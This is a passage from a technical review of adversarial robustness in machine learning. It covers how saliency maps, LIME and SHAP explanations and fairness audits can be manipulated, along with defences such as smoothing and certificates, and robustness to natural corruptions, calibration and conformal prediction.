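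People who receive a counterfactual explanation often want to act on it, but this won't help them if it is merely an adversarial example. A credit model might switch to "approve" when an applicant has one more bank account and slightly lower rent, because of an accident in how it fitted its training data. Opening the account doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay. The bank may also correct the fault or retrain the model before the applicant returns, and then the changes no longer lead to approval. But the same counterfactual is valuable to the model's developer, because it reveals a fault.

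One remedy is to search only for plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real examples of the desired class. An applicant would then see changes that make the application resemble those that were approved. But this can make the explanation less faithful to the model. If the model responds to an odd combination of accounts and rent, a search that avoids odd combinations will hide that. Altmeyer and colleagues raised this objection and built a search that favours inputs the model associates with the desired class, whether or not they resemble real data.

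Another remedy is to change the model, so that a faithful counterfactual is also plausible. Senthilkumar tested this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), using a version of Altmeyer and colleagues' search. For each of two datasets, he trained one small network in the ordinary way and three against attacks of increasing strength. He then measured how far the counterfactuals lay from their nearest neighbours among real examples of the desired class.

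On MNIST, adversarial training made the counterfactuals more plausible, and stronger attacks in training increased the effect. This fits the recognisable change of digit that De Palma and colleagues found in a network trained for robustness. On California house prices, a table of eight features per district, the benefit was clear only for counterfactuals close to the decision boundary and disappeared when the search went further into the desired class. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training had moved the network's most typical inputs for a class away from the real data. The evidence that robust training improves counterfactuals is therefore weaker for tabular data such as loan applications, where people most need advice they can follow.

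## The view that explanations are themselves targets of attack

A program that explains a prediction is a function, like the model that makes the prediction. It takes a model f and an input x and returns an explanation g(f, x). Anyone who can influence the model or the input may therefore be able to change the explanation. Verifiers and counterfactual methods produce explanations by searching for adversarial examples, but the same kind of search can also be used to attack explanations.

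People act on explanations, so an attacker may gain from changing one. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe one who alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves. A radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal this attack, because the diagnosis is still correct.

A stable prediction and a stable explanation are separate properties. An attacker who changes the input can alter a linear classifier's answer but not its gradient, which is the same everywhere. An explanation can also change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose a lender scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, max(x₁, x₂). For incomes of (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00 and the input gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the first income. For (0.99, 1.00), the score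 is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1).

The attacker may also be the model's owner, whom research on adversarial examples usually treats as the defender. For example, when a regulator asks a bank to explain its credit model, the bank may have a reason to mislead, and it controls the model, the explanation method and often the data.

### What the attacker changes and what stays the same

Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks by what the attacker changes and what has to stay the same for the attack to go unnoticed. The table adapts their scheme. A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns from altered training data and produces when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker.

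| Attack | The attacker changes | Stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input, slightly | Prediction | Different explanation |
| Poisoned reference data | Data used to compute the explanation | Model | Different explanation |
| Poisoned training data | Training data, and so the model | Nothing in particular | Different explanations |
| Model manipulation | The model's parameters | Predictions on the data | Different explanations throughout |
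| Adversarial model | The whole model | Predictions on real data | Different explanations for some inputs |
| Backdoor that fools | Training data and an input | Prediction | Different explanation |
| Backdoor with a red herring | Training data and an input | Nothing in particular | Wrong prediction, with an explanation that distracts from it |
| Backdoor with full disguise | Training data and an input | Explanation | Wrong prediction that looks normally justified |
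| Trust manipulation | The explanation method | Model | A misleading account that still matches the model's outputs |

(Explanations can also leak information about the model or its training data, which is a different problem.)

The full disguise shows that looking for odd explanations may not reveal an attack. When Baniecki and Biecek surveyed defences of explanations in 2023, they found none that clearly addressed backdoors or poisoned data. Nobody had yet studied attacks designed to get around a particular defence, so much of the evidence for these defences comes from attacks that were not designed to get around them.

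### How a small change redraws a saliency map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the saliency maps of 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. They tested the input gradient and two related methods, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference image backwards through the layers). The attacks altered each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and left the predicted class unchanged. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

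Even after random changes of 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels, on average, were still among the top 1,000 for all three methods. This figure makes the change look larger than it is, because a thousand pixels are only about 2% of such an image, and importance can shift to a neighbouring pixel without a viewer noticing. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The designed attacks are much better evidence of a weakness because they moved the whole highlighted area.

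Explanations based on training examples were fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training images affected a prediction most. On a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential images on average stayed in the top five after a designed change of 8 levels to the input image. In one case, the network's confidence that a sunflower was a sunflower increased, while the training images ranked most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

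Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, or a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images per method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave similar results. The paper's third section explains why this works.

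An attacker can change a gradient-based explanation without changing the model's score. Inputs that get the same score form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving the input along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. A step of 0.1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about half a degree if the circle's radius is 10, and by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

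Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby points p and q with the same score, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the shortest distance between the points along the surface. A linear model has flat surfaces, so λ is zero and its map cannot change. A ReLU network has flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. The couple's lender is a small example, because the contour max(x₁, x₂) = 1 has a right-angled corner and the gradient turns by 90 degrees there.

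The inequality gives only an upper limit, so low curvature protects a gradient map, but a network with high curvature somewhere nearby might still be hard to attack. It also applies only to gradients, although the attacks in the experiments succeeded against other kinds of methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on the number of inputs. In a model whose score is a curved function q of a weighted sum, q(w·x), a change of ε per feature can alter the gradient by an amount that grows with the number of features, just as it can alter a linear classifier's score. But every entry of this model's gradient changes by the same factor, so the map gets brighter or darker while its pattern stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps, which would remove even that change. The curvature argument predicts this result, because the model's contours are flat.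 High dimension probably makes the attacks stronger, as they found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than the larger ImageNet ones, but it can do so only when the contours are curved.

Most of these attacks require the model's parameters, which limits them to developers, insiders and people who use public models. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) needed only a model's predictions and explanations to change the explanation maps of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer considerably more than random noise did. They measured only how much each map changed and did not steer it towards a chosen target, so an outsider can more easily distort an explanation than control what it shows.

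### Why LIME and SHAP can miss a biased rule

LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs instead of using gradients, and many of these inputs describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Because the model never makes real decisions about such people, it can behave in any way on these inputs without losing accuracy on real cases. The explanation, however, depends heavily on that behaviour.

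Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated the consequence using data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, crime rates in 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they wrote a rule that used only race or only gender, then built a model that applied this rule to realistic records and a harmless rule to everything else. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP correctly identified race or gender as decisive in the original rules. For the disguised models, Slack and colleagues report that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

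How well the disguise works depends on the model's ability to tell real records from artificial ones. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the Florida data and varied this ability, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. LIME held up until the score reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail at around 0.5, but gradually.

Gradient explanations have a similar weakness. Suppose that two features are always equal in real data, so x₁ = x₂. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then give the same score to every real person, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). A bank could choose whichever model has the most convenient explanation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves the general result. If real data lie on a smooth surface within the space of possible inputs, a model's outputs on that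 surface determine only the part of its gradient that runs along the surface. In the example, all three models agree on that part and differ only at right angles to the line x₁ = x₂.

Slack and colleagues' rules were extreme, so they are easier to catch than the failure of LIME and SHAP suggests. If a rule labeled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, an auditor could detect it by counting decisions by race, without any explanations. Explanations are more important when a model uses race more subtly, or when the auditor has too few real cases to count. A developer could exploit the same weakness in LIME and SHAP to disguise a model in those situations.

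### Smoothing, sampling and combining

Sharp bends make gradient maps unstable, so one defence is to smooth the bends. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which each ReLU is replaced by a smooth curve, log(1 + e^(βz))/β. The curve stays close to the ReLU when β is large. Lowering β makes it bend more gently and proportionally reduces their upper limit on manipulation. The original network still makes the predictions.

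For the couple with incomes of (1.00, 0.99), smoothing with β = 1 changes the gradient from (1, 0) to roughly (0.502, 0.498). For (0.99, 1.00) it gives (0.498, 0.502). The two explanations are now almost identical, but neither is the gradient of the lender's actual rule.

An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for a single ReLU, and found that their explanations look alike in deep networks. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while the other method needs only one forward and one backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked both smoothed methods directly, a fairer test than most defences in this area have had, and found each substantially harder to manipulate than its unsmoothed version.

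The alternative is to smooth the network itself during training, by penalising curvature or large differences between the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe several such methods. One of them, by Boopathy and colleagues, also made predictions more robust, as expected if the same bends contribute to both problems. Such training takes more computation, but the resulting map describes the network that makes the predictions.

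The obvious remedy for LIME and SHAP is to query the model with more realistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek report versions that sample inputs close to real cases, let the user rule out impossible combinations, or discard inputs that look abnormal. In one test on the US communities data, discarding abnormal inputs recovered much of the hidden importance of race in a disguised model.

Realistic sampling has a drawback when features are closely related. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, no realistic query can separate their effects, so the method has to divide the credit between them by some convention. It may then assign importance to race in a model that uses only postcode. A lawyer looking for indirect discrimination might welcome that result, but it describes what the model computes less accurately.

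The evidence for combining explanation methods is weaker. Averaging several saliency maps helped against attacks aimed at only one of them, which is unsurprising. Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, and the product identified the biased feature across a wider range of attempts to hide it than either method alone. But they acknowledge that they didn't build an attack against the combination. Without one, we can't tell whether the combination is harder to fool or whether the attacks they used just weren't designed for it. It is also unclear what the product means, since neither method's guarantees carry over to it.

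### Certificates for single pixels

Robustness certificates exist for explanations as well as predictions. Earlier certificates for saliency maps bounded a single similarity score for the whole image, so they did not show which parts of a map a reader could trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately.

1. Choose a percentage K and call the top K% of pixels in a saliency map important and the rest unimportant.
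2. Add random noise to the image, compute the map again and record each pixel's label. Repeat this 100 times.
3. If a statistical test shows that a pixel gets the same label in more than a share τ of all noisy copies, certify that label. Otherwise, abstain.

This works because a small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a pixel is important in a share p of the copies, then after a change of Euclidean length r, that share is still at least

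Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The majority label therefore cannot flip as long as r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(τ). Anani and colleagues used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The proof uses no facts about the network or the explanation method, so it applies to any of them.

They compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When they computed maps for ResNet-18 at the level of individual input pixels, most methods that pass signals backwards through the network, including the plain gradient, had almost no certifiable pixels. Two methods, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did well. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. LRP divides the score among the neurons of each layer, back to the pixels.

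High certification rates did not guarantee useful maps. At the network's last spatial layer, the plain gradient was among the most certifiable methods because it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues showed this with a second test, in which they combined four photographs of different classes into one image and checked whether the important pixels for a class lay in the right photograph. The plain gradient did no better than chance on this test, while RISE had a nearly perfect score when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. A third test, which deletes the certified pixels and measures the loss of confidence, was less reliable because deleting the meaningless grid also caused a steep drop, probably by damaging the image.

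The certified radius is very small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over them alters each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level on a 255-level scale. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks allowed changes of up to 8 levels, over a hundred times as much. The certificates also assume that the network stays the same, so they protect a radiologist from a tampered scan but don't help a regulator when a bank has tampered with its model.

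### Fairwashing and the limits of an audit

Fairwashing means choosing or constructing explanations that make an unfair model look fair. A company can do this by disguising the model, as Slack and colleagues did. It can also build many simple rule sets that match the model's outputs about equally well and publish the one that looks fairest. In a user study that Baniecki and Biecek describe, people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender and more when it mentioned features relevant to the task, although the explanations all closely matched the same model.

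The simplest form of fairwashing requires no tampering, because one decision usually has many correct counterfactual explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have received the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have received it if she had been a man. The lender has a stated policy of preferring explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given her the second explanation, which changes only one.

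Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a policy that fixes the lender's models, explanation methods and rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one. This is hard to audit because the lender can choose the ranking rule after seeing the candidates. In one of their examples, a woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job could change her gender and earn €3,000 more, or get a permanent job, earn €1,000 more and be a year older. Two common rules rank these options differently. The first option wins if the rule minimises the number of changed features. The second wins if the rule minimises distance on rescaled features, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044.

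They then used a standard dataset to test whether an auditor could detect a provider avoiding explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When the auditor had all the code and random seeds and the stated rule was distance, rerunning the code on ten cases exposed the selection. When the stated rule was the number of changed features, many candidates tied. The same ten cases showed nothing wrong, but 100 cases contained eight discrepancies.

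At a rate of 8%, an audit of ten randomly chosen cases would miss the selection 43% of the time, and an audit of 36 would catch it 95% of the time. A somewhat larger audit therefore solves this problem if the auditor has full access. It would not help if the ranking rule were chosen afterwards, because the provider's reports would then agree with the rule in every case.

Manipulation is harder to detect when the auditor has less access. An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds can compare only averages over many cases. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one restricted to non-sensitive features and one unrestricted. In 25 pairs the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better by that measure. An auditor who sees only the explanations, with no limits on what model or method might have produced them, cannot detect cherry-picking.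 Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should require reproducible procedures fixed in advance, and their results support this.

An auditor might ignore explanations and count decisions by group instead. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) studies a company that passes such an audit and then deploys a different model, which agrees with the audited one on every case the auditor inspected. The paper measures unfairness as the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company can widen this gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions it would have to reverse to make the gap as large as possible, B is the number of cases audited and s is the size of the larger group.

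Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and the audited model approves half of each. The company wants to approve the 500 people it refused in one group and refuse the 500 it approved in the other, so N is 1,000. An audit of 200 cases still lets the company open a gap of 0.8 between approval rates of 90% and 10%. Larger audits help, but the auditor would have to inspect 1,000 of the 2,000 people to rule out manipulation completely.

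This is a worst case in which the company can deploy any model it likes. The gaps were smaller in experiments with logistic regression and neural networks. The result also assumes that the auditor never returns. An auditor who kept the certified model could compare its answers with the decisions that ten randomly chosen people later received. Because the company reversed 800 of 2,000 decisions in the example, this check would find at least one mismatch more than 99% of the time. Checking decisions after deployment is therefore much more effective than enlarging the original audit.

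Popoola and Sheppard (2026) take the most pessimistic position in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They argue that fairwashing is a structural risk of every explanation computed after training, and that no such explanation can certify that a model reasons fairly. The example of two equal features supports their claim about certification, because models that rely on different features can behave identically on all real data. But an explanation can still reveal a problem, even if it can't certify that there is none. If SHAP reports that a credit model relies on gender, the bank needs to explain why, but a report that shows no such reliance is weak evidence of fairness when the bank has a motive to mislead.

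### When an unstable explanation is accurate

Ghorbani and colleagues raised the main objection to this view in their own paper. The attack changes the input, and the new saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at that new input. The network is therefore fragile, but the explanation method works correctly, and forcing the map to stay the same would make it less faithful. For the lender who uses the higher of two incomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both exactly right, and smoothing hides the rule's switch from one income to the other.

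The reply is that hardly anyone who looks at a saliency map wants to know the slope at a single point. A couple with incomes of 1.00 and 0.99 wants to know which income mattered, and the sensible answer is that either would have been enough. The logical definition gives the same answer, since each income on its own is an abductive explanation if approval requires a score of 0.9. The smoothed gradient gives the two incomes nearly equal weights, so it is closer to that answer than the exact gradient is.

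Which side is right depends on how the reader will use the explanation. A developer looking for weaknesses should keep the unsmoothed map, because wherever it changes sharply, so does the network's behaviour. A radiologist needs a reason that also holds for scans indistinguishable from this one. If invisible noise can move the highlighted region, the map gives no good reason to cut in one place rather than another, however accurately it reports the gradient. Anani and colleagues' method handles this case sensibly by abstaining on unstable pixels. Any smoothed map should also come with the size of the neighbourhood it averages over, because it describes that whole neighbourhood.

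The objection is weaker against the work on LIME and SHAP. The two methods may accurately describe how a disguised model treats the artificial queries, but the defendant wants to know how it decided a real case. Greater stability would not help, because the harmless-looking explanation may already be fully stable.

Smoothing the network can reduce the conflict between stability and faithfulness, since a smoother network has a gradient that is both accurate and stable. Whether adversarial training achieves this for saliency maps is a separate question. But some instability comes from the task. A lender who wants to use the higher of two incomes needs a rule whose gradient jumps where the incomes are equal, and training can smooth out that jump only by changing who gets a loan.

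## The view that reliability needs more than resistance to attackers

Models in use fail for many reasons that involve no attacker, such as snow covering a camera lens, a hospital buying a new scanner, or customers starting to behave differently from those in the training data. People who think reliability needs more than resistance to attackers argue that such failures are far more common than attacks, so a model's accuracy under tiny worst-case changes is a poor guide to its reliability. The claim about frequency rests on argument rather than a count of incidents, but researchers have tested the conclusion by checking whether networks that resist attacks also cope better with other changes.

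### Attackers who don't need small changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all studied an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an imperceptible change, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The car has to cope with fallen signs even when there is no attacker, because wind also blows them over.

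They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs without altering them and waits for a mistake. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training more than doubled the share of unaltered images that the network got wrong, so it made this attack more than twice as effective.

Another of Mądry and colleagues' networks classifies handwritten digits and is designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, but by any amount, its accuracy fell to zero, although the digits stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

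### How errors in noise predict attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two kinds of robustness are nevertheless linked. Readers who want to follow this argument can start with the paper's fourth section.

Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong, and that a photograph lies at distance d from it. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many numbers the image has. The network makes an error when this part exceeds d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the error rate is μ, then

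d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n for an image of n numbers, which is about 39 for 150,528 numbers. The network therefore withstands 99% of random changes of about that length but fails after a well-chosen change about 170 times shorter. To move the boundary out to 0.5, the error rate in noise would have to fall to Φ(−5), or about three in ten million.

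Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the distances predicted by the formula with those of the nearest errors that projected gradient descent could find. The two were close for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. In one example, a network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were farther away than its errors in noise implied.

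A theorem shows that, whatever the shape of the boundary, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the typical noisy copy is farthest from an error when the boundary is flat. A network that makes a fair number of mistakes on noisy images therefore can't also resist small attacks on them. The theorem doesn't prove that the clean photograph is easy to attack, because it covers only noisy images.

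This gives developers a quick check. Several published defences had only spoiled the gradients that attacks rely on, and Ford and colleagues found that none of these improved accuracy in noise. Accuracy in noise can also help defend against attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns a classifier that does well in Gaussian noise into one with a guarantee against input changes that are small in Euclidean distance. Anani and colleagues' certificates for pixels are based on this idea.

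There is at least one exception, Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which became more robust to small changes but did no better in noise. Gaussian noise is also only one of the ways an image can be corrupted.

### What adversarial training does for fog and blur

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to everyday image damage. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Unlike an attack benchmark, it measures average accuracy over changes chosen without regard to the network being tested.

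Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by dividing its errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, against 100 for AlexNet by definition. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When they counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so the newer network was more accurate but lost about as much accuracy when images were corrupted.

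They also found that a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated, changed its answer 41% less often between neighbouring frames of slowly changing images.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows which corruptions adversarial training helps with. It compares adversarial training with ordinary training and with AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severities.

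| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Their explanation uses spatial frequency. Fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel has high frequency, and broad patches of light and dark have low frequency. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad patches. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, so it helps with noise and hurts with fog.

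Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the scoring. Average accuracy rose by almost four points, but the score based on error ratios worsened from 100 to 108. Fog explains much of the difference, because the error rate in fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a factor of 2.7. A developer should therefore look at the result for each corruption, since a car that drives through fog gains little from a high average on blur and noise.

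The frequency account is incomplete. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that natural images contain so much low-frequency information that a network can't easily learn to ignore it. They advise training on many kinds of change, and AutoAugment's better results support this.

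### Shifts that nobody designed

Simulated fog is still a computer edit to a photograph. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on unedited images as well. Some came from a new attempt to collect the ImageNet test set, some showed objects in unusual settings, and some were neighbouring video frames. This is the paper to read first on distribution shift, especially its second section, which separates robustness from accuracy.

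Suppose that model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B from 90% to 76%. B is still the more accurate, but A loses less. Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under the shift from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy under the shift − β(standard accuracy).

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% under the shift, and those with 90% reach 79%, then A has an effective robustness (ρ) of +7 points and B of −3. A useful method should raise both ρ and accuracy under the shift, because a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both standard and shifted data.

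On the new ImageNet test set, effective robustness correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (0.24) and almost not at all with robustness to attacks (−0.05). This is the best evidence for the fifth view because it covers many models and uses unaltered photographs.

The video frames were a partial exception. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, which resembles a small attack. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were less accurate on those worst frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points, because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

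Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects were a clearer exception. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on these images and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions lack much of the texture of photographs, so a network that relies less on fine detail may have an advantage.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but it didn't always work. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on the fresh test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

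### Models trained on the web

Developers have since followed that approach on a huge scale, which has made the older benchmarks hard to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections from the web already contain blur, noise and compression damage. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such damage before. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) gives this as the likely reason that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, withstand many common corruptions fairly well.

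Li, Klein and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images, but this is no longer true of the best models.

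Models that perform well on average still have odd weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models under 133 combinations of distortion and severity. On a benchmark of mainly visual questions, a severe reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Resampling and stretching lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Someone judging these images by eye would often guess wrong about which ones were hard for the models, so developers can't set safe limits by looking at examples.

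Taori and colleagues cite a comparable result for text by Belinkov and Bisk, who found that robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones. That work predates today's chatbots, so it is weak evidence about them.

Recent results on adversarial training are mixed. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings. *Generalist++* (2025) compares standard adversarial training with a method that combines learners trained on ordinary images and on attacked images. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100, the combined method raised the accuracy of the larger of two networks from 42.1% to 46.4%. Adversarial training may therefore lose accuracy under distribution shift partly because it reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

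### Confidence after adversarial training

If a model can't avoid errors, it should at least be less confident when it makes them. Adversarial training often helps with this. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) states its main finding in its title. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training substantially lowered calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, before and after temperature scaling.

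The correction can go too far. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) uses a signed calibration error, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. By this measure, adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident. This is likely because they learn their confidence on attacked images, which they classify correctly much less often than unaltered ones, so their confidence is too low on unaltered images. Under a distribution shift, where accuracy falls, this lower confidence may be about right.

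In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) address underconfidence by searching for inputs on which a network is less sure than it should be. They add these to the training data along with ordinary adversarial examples.

An attacker can also target a model's calibration without changing its answer. The small classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.82. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.4 can't change the answer, but can move the score anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9, which moves the confidence from 0.52 to 0.95. If the system passes uncertain cases to a person, the attacker can overwhelm that person with easy cases or keep a doubtful one from reaching them.

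*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) demonstrated attacks on the calibration of image classifiers and found that existing defences had serious limitations. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) emphasises that someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice such attacks, and proposes certificates that bound how far an attacker can worsen a model's calibration.

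### Conformal prediction and how an attack breaks it

Conformal prediction doesn't rely on the model's confidence being right. The chosen probability that its set of answers contains the true one is called the coverage. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, give a compact account of the usual version:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
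2. Score each one as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. For coverage of 1 − α, the threshold Q is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at most Q.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, Q is the 90th-lowest score. If Q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model then gives "dog" 0.48, "wolf" 0.32, "fox" 0.17 and "cat" 0.03, the set is {dog, wolf}.

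The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate, though a poor one produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over cases, so coverage may be much lower for one kind of patient or animal.

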